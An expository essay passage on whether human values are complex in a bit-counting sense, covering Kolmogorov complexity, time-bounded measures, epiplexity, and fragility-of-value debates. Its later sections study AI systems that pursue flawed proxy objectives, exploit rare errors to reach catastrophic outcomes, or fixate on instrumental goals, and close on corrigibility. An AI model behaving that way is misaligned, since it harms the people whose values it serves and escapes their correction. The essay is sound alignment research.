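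The languages behind these priors need not be as far apart as U and B. Leike and Hutter show that a translator for running ordinary programs in the dogmatic language adds at most log₂(1/ε) bits, rounded up, which is seven in this example. A translator for the other direction adds at most about as many bits as it takes to describe the ordinary language, the policy π and the number ε. If the ordinary language is compact and the policy is as simple as doing nothing, both translators could be well within Kolmogorov's hundreds of bits. Two languages can therefore assign similar complexities to everything and still lead to completely different behaviour.

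The usual remedy is to make the agent explore. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (Leike, 2016) proves that an agent using Thompson sampling eventually does as well as the best possible policy. Such an agent picks a hypothesis at random, in proportion to its current probability, and acts for a while as though it were true. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) also recommends this method against bad priors. But exploration can be dangerous, because some mistakes can't be undone. Leike and Hutter describe another exploring agent that has to take actions it knows are very likely to have extremely bad results.

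These results are about an agent's beliefs about its environment, including how rewards are assigned, and don't measure the number of bits in anyone's values. But they undermine one argument from the invariance theorem, that it can't matter which of two languages an AI's prior is based on because both give nearly the same count.

### Complexity as a matter of interpretation

*Is Complexity an Illusion?* (Bennett, 2024) argues that complexity is a property of how a system interprets things, not of the things themselves. Bennett defines a fact as the set of possible states of the world in which it holds, a vocabulary as a collection of facts, and a statement as a combination of facts from the vocabulary. The complexity of a statement is the number of facts in the shortest equivalent statement.

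In a vocabulary with the facts "it is raining" and "it is cold", saying that it is cold and raining takes two facts. If the vocabulary also has a single fact for cold rain, it takes one. Bennett then considers a vocabulary that contains every possible fact, which amounts to having no particular interpreter. Every statement is equivalent to a single fact in that vocabulary, so "the world is as people would want it to be" is as simple as a description of any random collection of states.

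Bennett counts words rather than bits, but a vocabulary this large needs long words. With n possible states there are 2^n facts, so a code that gives every fact the same length uses n bits for each. Measured in bits, all facts are therefore equally complex rather than equally simple. Bennett's conclusion still holds, because in either unit no fact is simpler than another until someone chooses a smaller vocabulary or gives some words shorter codes.

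Bennett accepts that simple rules tend to generalise well, and explains this by saying that useful vocabularies aren't arbitrary. A process such as natural selection favours versatile systems with limited resources, and these do best if the most widely applicable rules have short forms. If so, an actual brain or AI has its own vocabulary, which we can study instead of arguing about which vocabulary is natural.

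### The learner's own language

Some researchers have tried to base the choice of reference language on the learner or its environment. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) accepts that no universal machine is canonical. It points out that an intelligence test based on a very simple machine would mostly reward skill at small abstract puzzles, and suggests that for agents that have to cope with the real world, a complex reference machine should closely resemble the structure of that world. *Universal Induction with Varying Sets of Combinators* (2013) observes that researchers who want to solve even slightly interesting problems would like to use an advanced programming language but usually have little basis for choosing its details.

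Romano and colleagues built a language to fit human minds, which describes strings of zeros and ones using operations that come easily to people, such as printing and repeating. They left out the power to calculate because people don't notice, for example, that a string consists of the first 40 binary digits of π. When they asked volunteers to produce random strings, the results were simpler in this language than a computer's pseudo-random strings. A version of the language adjusted to one person's earlier strings predicted that person's later strings better than an average version did. For this narrow task, experiments can test which language fits best, and the answer differs slightly from person to person.

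An AI's architecture and training procedure could supply a language in the same way. Before any feedback arrives, they make some goals more likely to result from training than others. If the probability that a system ends up with the target is p, the matching code length is log₂(1/p). This number doesn't depend on an arbitrary choice of programming language, although someone still has to define the target and what counts as reaching it. It is also the relevant number for the argument about feedback, since the people who train a particular system want to know how much more information that system needs. The number can be low because the system already contains much of the information. Delahaye and Zenil describe how complexity can be "buried" in a machine, and in a language model most of the buried bits presumably come from human text.

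The number would depend on the learning system as well as on human values. A different architecture would give a different number, and so would the same architecture after more pretraining. "Human values are complex" would then be a claim about some class of learners, and evidence from one class might not apply to another. We can learn little about the count for a neural network from an estimate based on bytes of DNA or pages of textbooks. Similarly, the few hundred bits that adapt one language model to one task are weak evidence about the count for anything else.

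The invariance theorem, the only theorem that connected the counts, also stops applying when we move to the learner's language. It covers only universal languages, which can run any program. Romano and colleagues' language isn't universal, and neither is the set of functions that a neural network of fixed size can represent. A target that is easy to specify in one learner's language may be impossible to specify in another's at any length, so a translator between the two isn't guaranteed to exist.

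## What uncomputability and computing time do to the count

If everyone agreed on what human values are and on a universal reference language, the Kolmogorov complexity of human values would be a definite number, but there is no general method for finding it. The shortest program might also take longer to run than the universe will last, so a developer who learned the number might have no use for it.

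### Why no program can compute it

Shalizi gives a short proof, due to Nohre, that no program can calculate K(x) for every string x. Suppose such a program, P, exists. Then we can write a program V that goes through all strings from the shortest up, uses P to find the complexity of each, and prints the first one whose complexity is greater than V's length. There must be such a string, since only finitely many programs are no longer than V. Call it z. Since V is a program that prints z, the complexity of z is at most V's length. But V chose z because its complexity was greater than V's length, which is a contradiction, so P can't exist.

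V has to contain its own length, which may look suspicious, but Bédard's version avoids this by using a fixed threshold B. Suppose P and the other instructions take 10,000 bits, and let B be 20,000. Writing B into the program in a form that marks its own end takes about 2 log₂ B + 1 bits, or 30. The whole program is then about 10,030 bits long, yet it prints a string that supposedly has no program of 20,000 bits or fewer. A large enough B produces this contradiction however long P is, because the number of bits needed to write B down grows much more slowly than B itself.

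Bédard presents this as a formal version of Berry's paradox, which concerns "the smallest number that cannot be described by twenty syllables or less". That phrase has only nineteen syllables, yet it seems to describe the number. The paradox disappears for Kolmogorov complexity because only programs count as descriptions. The corresponding phrase about bits identifies a string but doesn't give a computer any way to find the string.

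The theorem rules out a single program that computes the complexity of every string. It doesn't rule out finding the complexity of one particular string, such as a specification of human values. A different theorem is relevant to that case.

### Upper bounds, lower bounds and Chaitin's limit

Let v again be a complete specification of human values, written as a string. At least one program prints v, namely the one that contains v and copies it out. Program lengths are whole numbers, so the programs that print v have a smallest length, whether or not anyone ever finds it.

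The length of any program that prints v is an upper bound on K(v). Someone with unlimited time could run all possible programs side by side and record the length of the shortest one that has printed v so far. That length can only fall, and it eventually reaches K(v). But no one could be sure that it had, because a shorter program that is still running might later print v.

A lower bound is a claim that no program below a certain length prints v. Gregory Chaitin proved that any formal system, meaning a fixed set of axioms and rules of inference, can establish such claims only up to some constant. The proof resembles the one above. If a system proves only true statements, we can write a program that lists its proofs one after another. When the program reaches a proof that some string y has a complexity greater than k, it prints y and stops. The program contains the axioms, the rules and the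 number k, but if k is large enough, it is still shorter than k bits. It would then print a string that, according to the proof, no program that short can print. The system therefore can't prove that any string has a complexity greater than k.

The constant is roughly the length of the shortest program that lists the system's theorems. Bédard illustrates this with ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, which are strong enough for almost all of mathematics. If ZFC's complexity is 5,000 bits, it can't prove that any particular 6,000-bit string has a complexity above 5,000, even though all but a tiny fraction of them do. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) report in *From Entropy to Epiplexity* that on typical machines the constant is often no more than a few thousand bits.

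"Human values need at least N bits" is a lower bound, so nobody can prove it from the usual axioms once N passes some limit. A page of Python with 3,000 characters takes up 24,000 bits, so Yudkowsky's claim that Frankena's list of values won't fit on one page is probably beyond that limit. Adding axioms raises the limit only by about as many bits as they contain. Someone could add the axiom that K(v) is greater than a million, but the axiom would have to contain v, and adding it would mean assuming the conclusion.

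None of this is evidence that human values are simple, since nobody can prove a large lower bound for the text of *War and Peace* either. People can still argue for a lower bound from how a string was produced, as they can for a record of coin tosses. An argument that human values are complex can also rest on their origins, as Heylighen's does, or on the failure of past attempts to specify them briefly. Chaitin's limit doesn't apply to the lower bounds that Marklund and colleagues and Cao prove, because those bounds are on averages over a stated prior, not on the complexity of one string.

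A short program that specifies human values would therefore settle the debate in favor of those who think the values are simple, but those who think they take a billion bits can only point out that nobody has produced one.

### A universe in 500 bits

Chaitin's limit would matter little if everyone accepted good arguments instead of proofs. The definition of K also allows unlimited running time, which is a harder problem because it means K may be the wrong quantity to argue about.

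Yudkowsky's *Complexity and Intelligence* (2008) describes a program that starts from the laws of physics and simulates the whole universe, including every region of space and every quantum branch, from the Big Bang to the end. He puts its length at "500 bits, or whatever the size of the true laws of physics" turns out to be. Five hundred bits is about one line of text, but the program's output would include every brain that ever existed and every moral judgement anyone ever made.

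Part of a program's output can take many more bits to specify than the whole output. To print only the Earth, a program has to specify where the Earth is, and Yudkowsky thinks there are so many branches that this would take about as many bits as listing the positions of all the Earth's atoms. Similarly, a very short program can print every million-bit string in order, but printing just one of them usually takes a program about a million bits long.

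The post also describes a program that simulates evolution among 10^44 competing organisms and prints the one with the highest score. However intricate the winner is, its Kolmogorov complexity is no greater than the length of that program. If someone intervened in the simulation to make a few million random changes, the complexity would rise sharply, because a description would now have to include the changes.

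Human values could resemble the Earth or the winner of the tournament. If they depend on many accidents of the Earth's history, a program has to specify those accidents, so starting from the laws of physics saves few bits. If evolution often produces something close to human values, a program needs only the laws and a way to choose among the results.

In his later entry on complexity of value, Yudkowsky considers the second possibility. He imagines a fairly simple Turing machine, with perhaps 100 states, that picks out value by re-running evolutionary histories, creating and discarding a hundred billion intelligent species to find one relatively similar to humanity. If the machine uses two symbols, its table of instructions takes about 1,700 bits. Specifying which of the hundred billion species to keep takes only about 37 bits, far fewer than locating the Earth, because any sufficiently similar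 species will do. But nobody could know which 37 bits to write without running the histories, or predicting them equally well, and then recognising a suitable species.

The entry excludes this machine because it would need an unrealistic amount of computing power and would commit an unacceptable amount of "mindcrime", which means wronging the simulated people. Faster computers might remove the first objection but not the second. Both objections matter to the truth condition for the complexity of value thesis, which is limited to workable and acceptable methods, but K has no such limits. If the machine exists, human values have a Kolmogorov complexity of less than 2,000 bits, but this would not make it any easier to give them to an AI. Showing that the machine doesn't exist would mean ruling out each of about 2^1,700 machines, including those that never stop.

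The practical claim is that developers have no short specification of human values that an AI could use. A bit count can support this claim only if it includes some limit on computation. Dearnaley also chose to include such a limit when setting aside the ten-gigabyte figure.

### Setting a time limit

Kolmogorov remarked at the end of his 1965 paper that some objects have very short programs but that reconstructing them would take unrealistically long computations (quoted in Semenov, Shen and Vereshchagin, *Kolmogorov's Last Discovery?*, 2023). He planned to study how complexity depends on the computational difficulty allowed, but he never published another paper on time limits.

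The time-bounded complexity K^t(x) is the length of the shortest program that prints x in at most t steps. It falls as t increases, until it equals K(x). Semenov and colleagues point out that, for a given x, it is therefore a function of t rather than a single number.

K^t can be far larger than K. Let x be the first million-bit string, in alphabetical order, that no shorter program prints within 2^100 steps. Such a string exists because some million-bit strings have no shorter program at all. Under that time limit, x takes at least a million bits to specify. Without the limit, a short program can find x by running every program of less than a million bits for 2^100 steps and picking the first million-bit string that none of them prints. That program needs only the search instructions, the string length and the number of steps, which might take a few hundred bits in a compact language.

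A time limit removes the obstacle that Chaitin found. To check whether K^t(v) is at least N, one can run every program shorter than N bits for t steps and see whether any prints v. The check always ends, so every true lower bound has a proof. But for large N the check would take far too long, since there are about 10^30 programs shorter than 100 bits.

Time limits also break a rule for adding up bits. With unlimited time, the complexity of a pair of objects equals the complexity of one plus the extra bits needed for the other, up to a small error, and the order makes no difference. Luc Longpré and Sarah Mocas showed that this fails under time limits if one-way functions exist, which are functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Multiplying large primes seems to be one. A decoder that has two 1,000-bit primes needs only a short instruction to produce their product, but as far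 as anyone knows, one that has only the product needs hundreds of extra bits to produce the primes in a reasonable time.

Armstrong and Kokotajlo disagreed about how many extra bits are needed to get from a policy to the planner and reward function behind it, and their dispute depended on a sum of this kind. It may be easy to calculate behaviour from a planner and a reward function but very hard to work out the planner and reward function from behaviour. The number of extra bits could therefore be large with a time limit, even if it is close to zero without one.

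### Adding the cost of time

Leonid Levin's measure, written Kt, doesn't need a fixed time limit. Lu and Oliveira (2022), in *Theory and Applications of Probabilistic Kolmogorov Complexity*, define it as the smallest possible value of

program length + log₂(number of steps),

with the logarithm rounded up, over all programs that print the string.

Suppose only two programs specify human values. One has 1,000 bits and takes 2^300 steps, and the other has 1,200 bits and takes 2^40. Kolmogorov complexity is the length of the shorter program, so the count is 1,000 bits. Under Levin's measure, the first program scores 1,300 and the second 1,240, so the count is 1,240. An ordinary computer could run the second program in minutes. The first would take about 2 × 10^90 steps, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

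The logarithm reflects the work of searching for a program by trying them all. Each extra bit of length doubles the number of programs to try, and allowing each program twice as many steps also doubles the work. Doubling the running time therefore counts the same as adding one bit.

Levin's measure is computable in principle. *Information in propositional proofs and algorithmic proof search* (2021) puts it between log₂ n and n + log₂ n plus a constant for a string of n bits. For a million-bit string, a search can therefore ignore programs that score much above 1,000,020, which leaves a finite number of programs to run for a finite number of steps.

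Like any code length, Levin's score corresponds to a prior. A program of length L that takes t steps gets a weight of about (2^−L)/t, so doubling the running time halves the weight. Jürgen Schmidhuber's "speed prior" (2002) likewise favours programs that are both short and fast. In the example, a prior based on length alone makes the 1,000-bit program 2^200 times as probable as the 1,200-bit one. When the prior also accounts for running time, the 1,200-bit program is 2^60 (about a billion billion) times as probable as the 1,000-bit one.

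However, the time penalty in Levin's measure is too small to exclude the 100-state machine. Suppose that re-running all those evolutionary histories takes 10^100 steps. This adds only 333 bits, for a score of about 2,030, whereas a specification that filled one megabyte and ran in a second would score more than 8 million. Human values would still be simple by Levin's measure, because of a program that nobody could ever run. Excluding that program would require a hard limit on the number of steps or a much higher penalty for each step.

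### Epiplexity

Both K^t and Levin's measure depend on whether a short program exists, even if nobody could find it. In *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity*, Goldberg, Nanashima and Oliveira (2026) argue that a theory of efficient learning needs time-limited descriptions and an account of how hard they are to find. They call Kolmogorov complexity "not by itself an adequate foundation for computational learning".

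Finzi and colleagues use pseudorandom generators to illustrate the difficulty. A pseudorandom generator expands a short secret seed into a long string that looks random. The generator and its seed form a short, fast program for that string, so the string's count is low under both measures. But if the generator is secure, an observer without the seed can't predict the next bit noticeably better than by guessing, however much data they see.

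Their alternative, epiplexity, measures how much structure an observer with limited computing power can learn from data. Let X be data from a random source, and let T be a time limit. Consider every program P that can, within T, both calculate the probability of any possible data and generate samples with those probabilities. For each program, add its length to the average number of bits needed to encode the data using its probabilities:

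|P| + E[log₂ 1/P(X)].

The epiplexity of X is the length of the program with the smallest total. The second term for that program is the time-bounded entropy, the part of the data that remains unpredictable. For fair coin tosses, the best program is very short and almost the whole total is entropy. The same is true of pseudorandom strings if the observer doesn't have the seed.

Chess shows why the time limit matters. The rules take a few hundred bytes, and a short program could play perfectly by examining every possible continuation, given an astronomical amount of time. DeepMind's AlphaZero, which learned by playing against itself, instead uses a neural network with tens of millions of parameters. A player with limited computing time needs far more information than the short program contains.

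Finzi and colleagues tested the idea on elementary cellular automata. Eight bits are enough to specify a rule, one for each possible combination of a cell and its two neighbours. They trained transformers, the type of neural network behind most language models, to predict what a row of 64 cells would look like after 48 steps. Under rule 15, the models learned the task quickly, and both epiplexity and entropy were low. Under rule 30, they made no progress, so the data had high entropy but almost no epiplexity. Under rule 54, they kept improving slowly, and epiplexity was high.

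In a further experiment with rule 54, the models had to predict the row after 64 steps, and the test set contained 100 million tokens. Some models predicted the final row directly, while others first wrote out intermediate rows, in 2, 4, 8 or 16 stages. At small computing budgets, direct prediction gave the shortest total description. The epiplexity of the direct models rose with the budget, probably because they were learning more about the patterns that travel along the row and collide. Beyond a certain budget, the models with 16 stages did better, and both the total description length and the epiplexity dropped abruptly. Finzi and colleagues think these models had learned to apply the simple rule repeatedly. The models with 2, 4 or 8 stages never had an advantage.

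The 8-bit rule was the same throughout, but a model without enough compute to apply it 64 times needed a longer program to predict its results. This is a small, measurable version of the 500-bit universe, in which a description of human values would be long for anyone without enough compute to run the physics. Finzi and colleagues expect sudden drops to be uncommon with natural data, where more compute usually reveals more structure. They accept that simulating physics might be a much shorter way to model such data, but think it probably takes more compute than any physically possible observer could have.

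Applying epiplexity to human values would require a body of data, such as a large collection of moral judgements. Epiplexity would then be the length of the best model of those judgements that can run within a set time limit, including any information the model needs about how people phrase and misreport them. This length would typically grow with the size of the collection, and the figure would also depend on how researchers estimated it. The easier of Finzi and colleagues' two methods adds up how much worse a model predicts during training than at the end, and it usually gives a figure several times larger than their more rigorous method does.

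### Choosing a budget

All these replacements make the answer depend on a budget or on a price for time. Suppose that, besides the two programs in the example above, there is a third that specifies human values in one megabyte and takes 2^30 steps. The count then depends on the limit:

| Steps allowed | Shortest program that finishes | Bits in human values |
|---|---|---|
| No limit | The one that takes 2^300 steps | 1,000 |
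| 2^83, or about 10^25 | The one that takes 2^40 steps | 1,200 |
| 2^35 | The one that takes 2^30 steps | 8,000,000 |

People who gave these three answers would agree about human values and about every program. Levin's measure gives a fourth answer, 1,240, and requires choosing how many bits to add for computing time instead of choosing a time limit. The number of steps also depends on the machine, and Semenov and colleagues note that no model of computation is the right one.

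The physicist Charles Bennett found a related instability when he tried to measure an object's "logical depth", the amount of computing that went into it. He considered using the running time of the object's shortest program. But a much faster program may be only slightly longer, so a tiny change in the object could change the running time enormously. He therefore defined depth as the running time of the fastest program that exceeds the shortest by no more than a chosen number of bits. In the example, allowing 100 extra bits leaves the depth at 2^300 steps, and allowing 200 reduces it to 2^40.

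For the argument about feedback, a natural budget is the computing available for training. Training Llama 3 70B, a large language model, took roughly 10^25 operations, according to Finzi and colleagues. Although an AI may have to judge each plan in seconds, its developers could run the 1,200-bit program once during training and store the result in a larger, faster form. They would still need to supply only 1,200 bits, although the stored version might fill a megabyte.

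That budget grows as computers and algorithms improve, so a description that is useless today may become usable later. In 1979 the computer scientist Leonard Adleman gave the example of "the largest prime factor of 2^136 + 1", a very short description of a long number. Computing the number from that description took a lot of work at the time, but a laptop can now do it in seconds.

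## How close a match has to be

The three programs in the table above print exactly the same specification of human values. A developer would presumably accept an AI whose values differed slightly from the target, and a looser match usually takes fewer bits. Dearnaley asked how bad it would be to get human values 99.9% right. The answer depends on what the missing 0.1% contains and what the AI does with the other 99.9%.

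### The price of precision

Suppose human values consisted of 100 weights between 0 and 1, one for each thing people care about, and the decoder already had the list of those things. Specifying a weight to a precision of 0.1 means picking one of ten equal intervals. If all ten are equally likely, this takes log₂ 10, or about 3.32 bits, so the 100 weights take about 332 bits. At a precision of 0.001, there are 1,000 intervals for each weight, and the total is about 997 bits. Each further decimal place adds about 332 bits, so exact weights would take infinitely many bits.

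Some exact numbers, such as 1/3, have short descriptions. But there are far more numbers between 0 and 1 than programs, so a weight drawn at random from that range almost certainly has no finite description. Unless the true weights happen to have finite descriptions, the number of bits is finite only once someone states a tolerance.

In this example, small errors in the weights cause only a small loss. Suppose an outcome scores between 0 and 1 on each of the 100 things, and its value is the weighted sum, which is at most 100. If the decoder uses the midpoint of each interval, a precision of 0.1 puts each weight off by at most 0.05, so the value of any outcome is off by at most 5. An AI that maximises the slightly wrong sum can lose at most twice that, because it might overrate the outcome it picks by 5 and underrate the best one by 5. So 332 bits limit the loss to 10 points, and 997 bits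 limit it to 0.1. More generally, if a proxy reward is within ε of the true reward for every outcome, maximising the proxy loses at most 2ε of true reward.

### Two theories of approximate description

Shannon's rate-distortion theory deals with approximate reports of a random source. Someone first chooses a distortion measure d(x, y), which gives the harm done by receiving y when the truth is x, and then a limit D on the average distortion. The rate is the smallest mutual information between the truth X and the report Y that keeps within the limit:

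R(D) = min I(X; Y), subject to E[d(X, Y)] ≤ D.

Shannon proved that no code can use fewer bits per outcome than this, and that codes for long runs of outcomes can come arbitrarily close to it. Suppose each of a person's yes-or-no judgements is equally likely to be yes or no, regardless of the others. Reporting 1,000 of them exactly takes 1,000 bits. If 1% of the reports may be wrong, it takes about 919 bits, and if 10% may be wrong, about 531. If half may be wrong, it takes no bits, because the listener can do that well by guessing.

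This is an average over all the values a person might have had, so it requires a prior. The equivalent for a single object is the length of the shortest program that prints anything within the tolerance. Vergara-Browne and colleagues measured something similar, the number of bits needed to bring a model up to a given test score.

Kolmogorov's structure function, which he proposed in the 1970s, splits the description of an object into two parts. The first part describes a finite set S that contains the object, using at most α bits. The second says which member of the set it is, which takes log₂|S| bits, where |S| is the number of members. The function gives the smallest possible second part for each α:

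h(α) = min log₂|S|, over all sets S that contain the object and have K(S) ≤ α.

For a record of a million tosses of a 90-to-10 coin, a short program can describe the set of all records with the same number of heads. Picking the actual record out of that set takes about 469,000 more bits. The description of the set captures everything regular about the record, and the remaining bits are accidental detail. Someone who thinks human values have a simple core might expect them to divide in the same way, and might be willing to drop the detail. h(α) can't show whether that is acceptable, because it measures only how many candidates remain, not how much worse they are than the right one. Rate-distortion theory accounts for how much worse they are, but only because someone has supplied the distortion measure d.

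### Ten bits short

In *Open Thread June 2010, Part 3* (2010), a LessWrong discussion page, users argued about how many bits an approximation of human values can leave out. After one user doubted that human values have a high Kolmogorov complexity, timtyler replied that they come mostly from genes and memes, which contain a lot of information. But timtyler also thought that the instruction to have as many grandchildren as possible comes fairly close to the values of any creature. SilasBarta disagreed, arguing that species reproduce in very different ways, so a description of human values would also have to specify the genes, the early environment and humanity's place in history.

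timtyler answered that an approximation can ignore details such as which jam Jim prefers, and that the environment mostly drops out, because the AI will live in the same world as the people. The information about that world isn't simple, but it is already there. SilasBarta replied that this makes a second person's values cheap to describe once the machine has the first person's, but does nothing for the first person's.

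SilasBarta and timtyler were assuming different decoders. The one timtyler assumed can learn from its surroundings, as Demski's agent does, so it needs only a pointer, whereas SilasBarta's has to get everything from the message.

SilasBarta and timtyler also meant different things by an approximation. SilasBarta defined it as a description within about ten bits of the truth. If an exact description takes 110 bits, an approximation supplies 100 and leaves 2^10, or 1,024, equally likely candidates, one of which is right. SilasBarta guessed that the rule about grandchildren falls about 500 bits short. timtyler considered a ten-bit limit absurdly strict, since ten bits is only about two characters of text.

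The number of missing bits doesn't measure how bad the remaining candidates are. If the ten missing bits settle ten preferences about jam, all 1,024 candidates are almost as good as the right one. Even 500 such bits would hardly matter. But if nine of the bits are about jam and the tenth determines whether anyone has to be conscious, half the candidates could be worthless. The grandchildren rule would be a poor approximation even if it were only ten bits short, because people who use contraception don't want as many grandchildren as possible.

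### The missing fifty bytes

The example of consciousness comes from Yudkowsky's entry on complexity of value, where he uses it to illustrate the fragility of value. He imagines that an exact specification of worthwhile happiness takes 1,000 bytes. An AI with 950 of those bytes might achieve 0% of the possible value instead of 95%, because it might understand everything about a life well lived except that someone has to experience it. Yudkowsky adds that labelled examples may not close such a gap. If every good life in the data belongs to a conscious person, for instance, the AI can't learn from the labels that consciousness matters.

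The share of bytes lost is a poor measure of distance because it depends on the encoding. The shortest description of anything has no redundancy, so losing part of it tends to do a lot of damage. With enough spare bytes for error correction, as on a compact disc, a decoder could lose 50 bytes and still recover the whole specification. Human values are fragile only if some small part of what people value matters so much that an outcome without it is worth almost nothing. Consciousness is a convincing example, but we can't tell from one example how common such parts are. Random gaps in a specification might usually leave out only minor things, such as jam.

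Two other participants in *Open Thread June 2010, Part 3* disagreed about what a partial match would be worth. Carl Shulman suggested that extra resources might add less and less to what people want. If so, an AI that gave human values a small weight and left people 1% of the reachable universe might provide most of the possible benefit. Vladimir Nesov replied that a small weight on the right values is different from a full weight on slightly wrong ones. The best outcome according to the slightly wrong values might be worthless by the right ones, and then people wouldn't get even the 1%. A tolerance therefore has to specify the kind of error as well as its size.

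### Are values as fragile as faces?

In 2019 the AI researcher Katja Grace questioned whether a small error would ruin everything. In the usual examples, a person writes a description of a good future and leaves out something like boredom or consciousness. Grace compared this to describing a face and forgetting to mention the nostrils. A machine-learning system trained on many faces also gets them slightly wrong, but its results usually still look very much like faces. She guessed that values learned from data would be wrong in this milder way.

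One commenter proposed a harder test, finding the image that a classifier rates as most cat-like and checking whether it looks like a cat. The commenter conceded that it might not, since researchers who adjust an image to activate a network's neurons as strongly as possible tend to get noise and strange repeating patterns. Programs that generate faces usually avoid this problem because they produce likely faces instead of searching for the highest-scoring one.

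John Wentworth thought Grace's version of the argument left out the hard part, which is that nobody has defined distance. Two descriptions that seem close together to a person may be far apart in a neural network's internal representation, and two that seem far apart may be close. He added that human values are certainly fragile under many mathematically simple measures of distance. Rohin Shah replied that machine learning seems good at finding suitable measures, as it has for images. Wentworth answered that networks learn measures useful for prediction, and that we couldn't tell whether a network had learned the measure humans use, because we don't know what that is.

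By the end of this exchange, their disagreement extended beyond values. Shah was predicting what would probably happen, while Wentworth wanted something that engineers could check beforehand, as they would simulate the world's largest bridge before building it. A loose match that is probably good enough may therefore be acceptable on Shah's approach but useless on Wentworth's, even if both accept the same bit count.

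Alex Turner, another alignment researcher, argued in a review of the discussion that both sides had overlooked the dynamics, meaning everything besides someone's motivations that affects how the future unfolds. He defined fragility as how much the value of the outcome changes when those motivations change slightly and the dynamics stay the same. The same flawed description of human values could be disastrous in an AI that searches for the highest-scoring outcome but not in a quantilizer, which picks at random from, say, the top 1% of actions. Two people who agree on the measure of distance can therefore disagree about fragility if one expects a single AI to take over quickly and the other expects many AIs that people keep adjusting.

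Wentworth preferred to keep the dynamics out of the definition of fragility, so that people could study it once and apply the results to many scenarios. He and Turner then agreed on this formulation: if u is the true value of each state of the world and u′ is a slightly wrong version of it, for which changes from u to u′ does the best reachable state according to u′ still score nearly as high as possible on u? Wentworth sketched a simple model in which value falls steeply in some directions from the best state and gently in others. An error does little harm if the reachable states differ from the best one only in the gentle directions. He acknowledged that the model has many problems, and neither of them had a theorem.

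### Theorems about imperfect objectives

Theorems do exist for particular kinds of error. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) studies an objective that omits some of what people care about. In its model, people care about L attributes of the world and always prefer more of each, but limited resources force trade-offs between them. A robot maximises a function of only some of these attributes. If the world settles into a final state, every omitted attribute ends up at its minimum, because otherwise the robot would reduce it further to gain a little more of an attribute the function includes.

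One of their examples is a system that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community, and the squares of the four amounts can add up to at most 100. An even split gives each attribute 5, for a total value of 20. If the system maximises only revenue and engagement and no amount can fall below zero, those two rise to about 7.1 each and the others drop to zero. The total is then about 14.1, so leaving out half of the attributes loses nearly 30% of the value.

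Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if an omitted attribute can fall far enough, the robot eventually pushes total utility below any given level, even if its objective omits only one attribute. The theorem also requires, roughly, that going too far in any direction is either impossible or bad. Diminishing returns in every attribute, together with some technical assumptions, are enough to meet this condition. So 99 attributes out of 100 can have negative value, much as 950 bytes out of 1,000 can, but only if the last attribute can get very bad and nothing stops the robot.

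Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization* also examines when maximising a simplified measure does harm, as when schools pursue test scores instead of education. According to *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026), Neth objected that the earlier model considers only objectives with attributes missing, whereas a simplified objective could include them all. Cross and colleagues therefore suppose that an AI cares about every attribute people care about, but may trade them off at different rates. Such an AI always ends up at a point where getting more of any attribute means giving up some of another, and some trade-off rates will lead it to whichever of these points people like least. For example, a restaurant's AI that values both meals served and customer satisfaction might serve as many meals as possible and satisfy nobody. The AI can reach the worst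 possible outcome overall only if the range of possible outcomes has an unusual shape. A list of attributes without weights is therefore not enough, though in the example of the 100 weights, another 332 bits would fix this.

Their other results concern objectives that are right almost everywhere. They call an AI's objective catastrophic if unlimited optimisation of it drives human value to its minimum, whatever the method of optimisation. In one example, an AI sets two switches at a railway junction. It agrees with people about three of the four settings but gives the highest score to the fourth, in which the trains collide. When people consider no state perfect, one wrong state is always enough to make an objective catastrophic. Twenty switches have about a million settings, so an AI could agree with people on more than 99.9999% of them and still choose the worst. If people consider some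 states perfect, the AI has to be wrong about all of those as well, so the requirement for avoiding catastrophe is less strict.

Cross and colleagues suppose that, after training in a continuous world, the learned objective differs from the true value function by more than α at a randomly sampled state with probability less than β. They prove that a catastrophic objective can meet this condition however small α and β are. The objective they construct matches the true value function except for a narrow spike at the worst state.

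This doesn't contradict the 2ε rule, which requires the error to be small for every outcome. A test on samples can show only that large errors are rare, and a strong optimiser may choose one of the rare outcomes where the error is large. Feedback on a sample of an AI's behaviour is therefore evidence of a weaker kind of closeness than the guarantee needs.

Cross and colleagues stress that they have shown only that such objectives exist, and they expect more natural ones to behave well. Estimating how likely such objectives are would require a prior over the objectives that training might produce. A simplicity prior is an obvious candidate, but they note that the result would then depend on the reference language. In a finite world, the spike doesn't need a long description either, because a program that already contains the true values needs only a short extra instruction to give the top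 score to whatever state those values rank lowest.

An error that looks small can also be large compared with the reward an agent can achieve. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes an agent with a terminal goal, which is good in itself, and an instrumental goal, which is useful only for reaching the terminal one. The proxy reward is correct except that it gives the instrumental goal a twentieth of the terminal goal's reward. Suppose the terminal goal gives a reward of 100, but after reaching it the agent has to spend about 1,000 steps in an ordinary state with no reward. Pursuing the terminal goal then earns about 0.1 per step, while staying at the instrumental goal earns 5 per step under the proxy, so the agent stays there forever. The error of 5 is small next to 100 but 50 times the best average the agent can earn. A guarantee of losing no more than 10 per step doesn't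 help, because an agent that earns nothing would still satisfy it.

### Weaker optimisation and fewer bits

Here is a numerical example of Turner's point about dynamics. Suppose an objective is badly wrong about one outcome in a million and ranks those outcomes highest. An AI that maximises the objective will always pick one of them. A quantilizer that picks at random from the top 1% of outcomes has only a 1 in 10,000 chance of doing so. Both AIs have the same objective, so it takes the same number of bits to specify.

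Marklund and colleagues prove a related result, which they call Goldilocks' Law. They take the very capable AI from their main theorem, which needs an enormous amount of information to be safe, and add a penalty for moving away from the best policies available to someone who knows nothing about the environment or the designer's wishes. However low the limit on the number of bits, there is a proxy within it and a penalty strength for which the AI does better than those policies. The result assumes finitely many policies and outcomes, and that some of the uninformed policies sometimes turn out better than others. It doesn't establish how large the improvement is, and with very few bits it could be tiny. Still, the number of bits needed for a useful AI depends on how hard the AI optimises. Nayebi's count of the communication needed for agreement also requires a choice of tolerance, because it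 has its own error parameters.

### An AI that accepts correction

In the theorems about catastrophe, the objective stays fixed while the AI keeps optimising. Yudkowsky concludes from the fragility of value that an AI with complex values needs some way to recover from errors, and that it must be corrigible, meaning that it prefers to accept people's corrections. Grace argued that if AI gains influence gradually, the outcome depends on whether people can correct its mistakes faster than its influence grows. She thought this was an empirical question that few people had studied.

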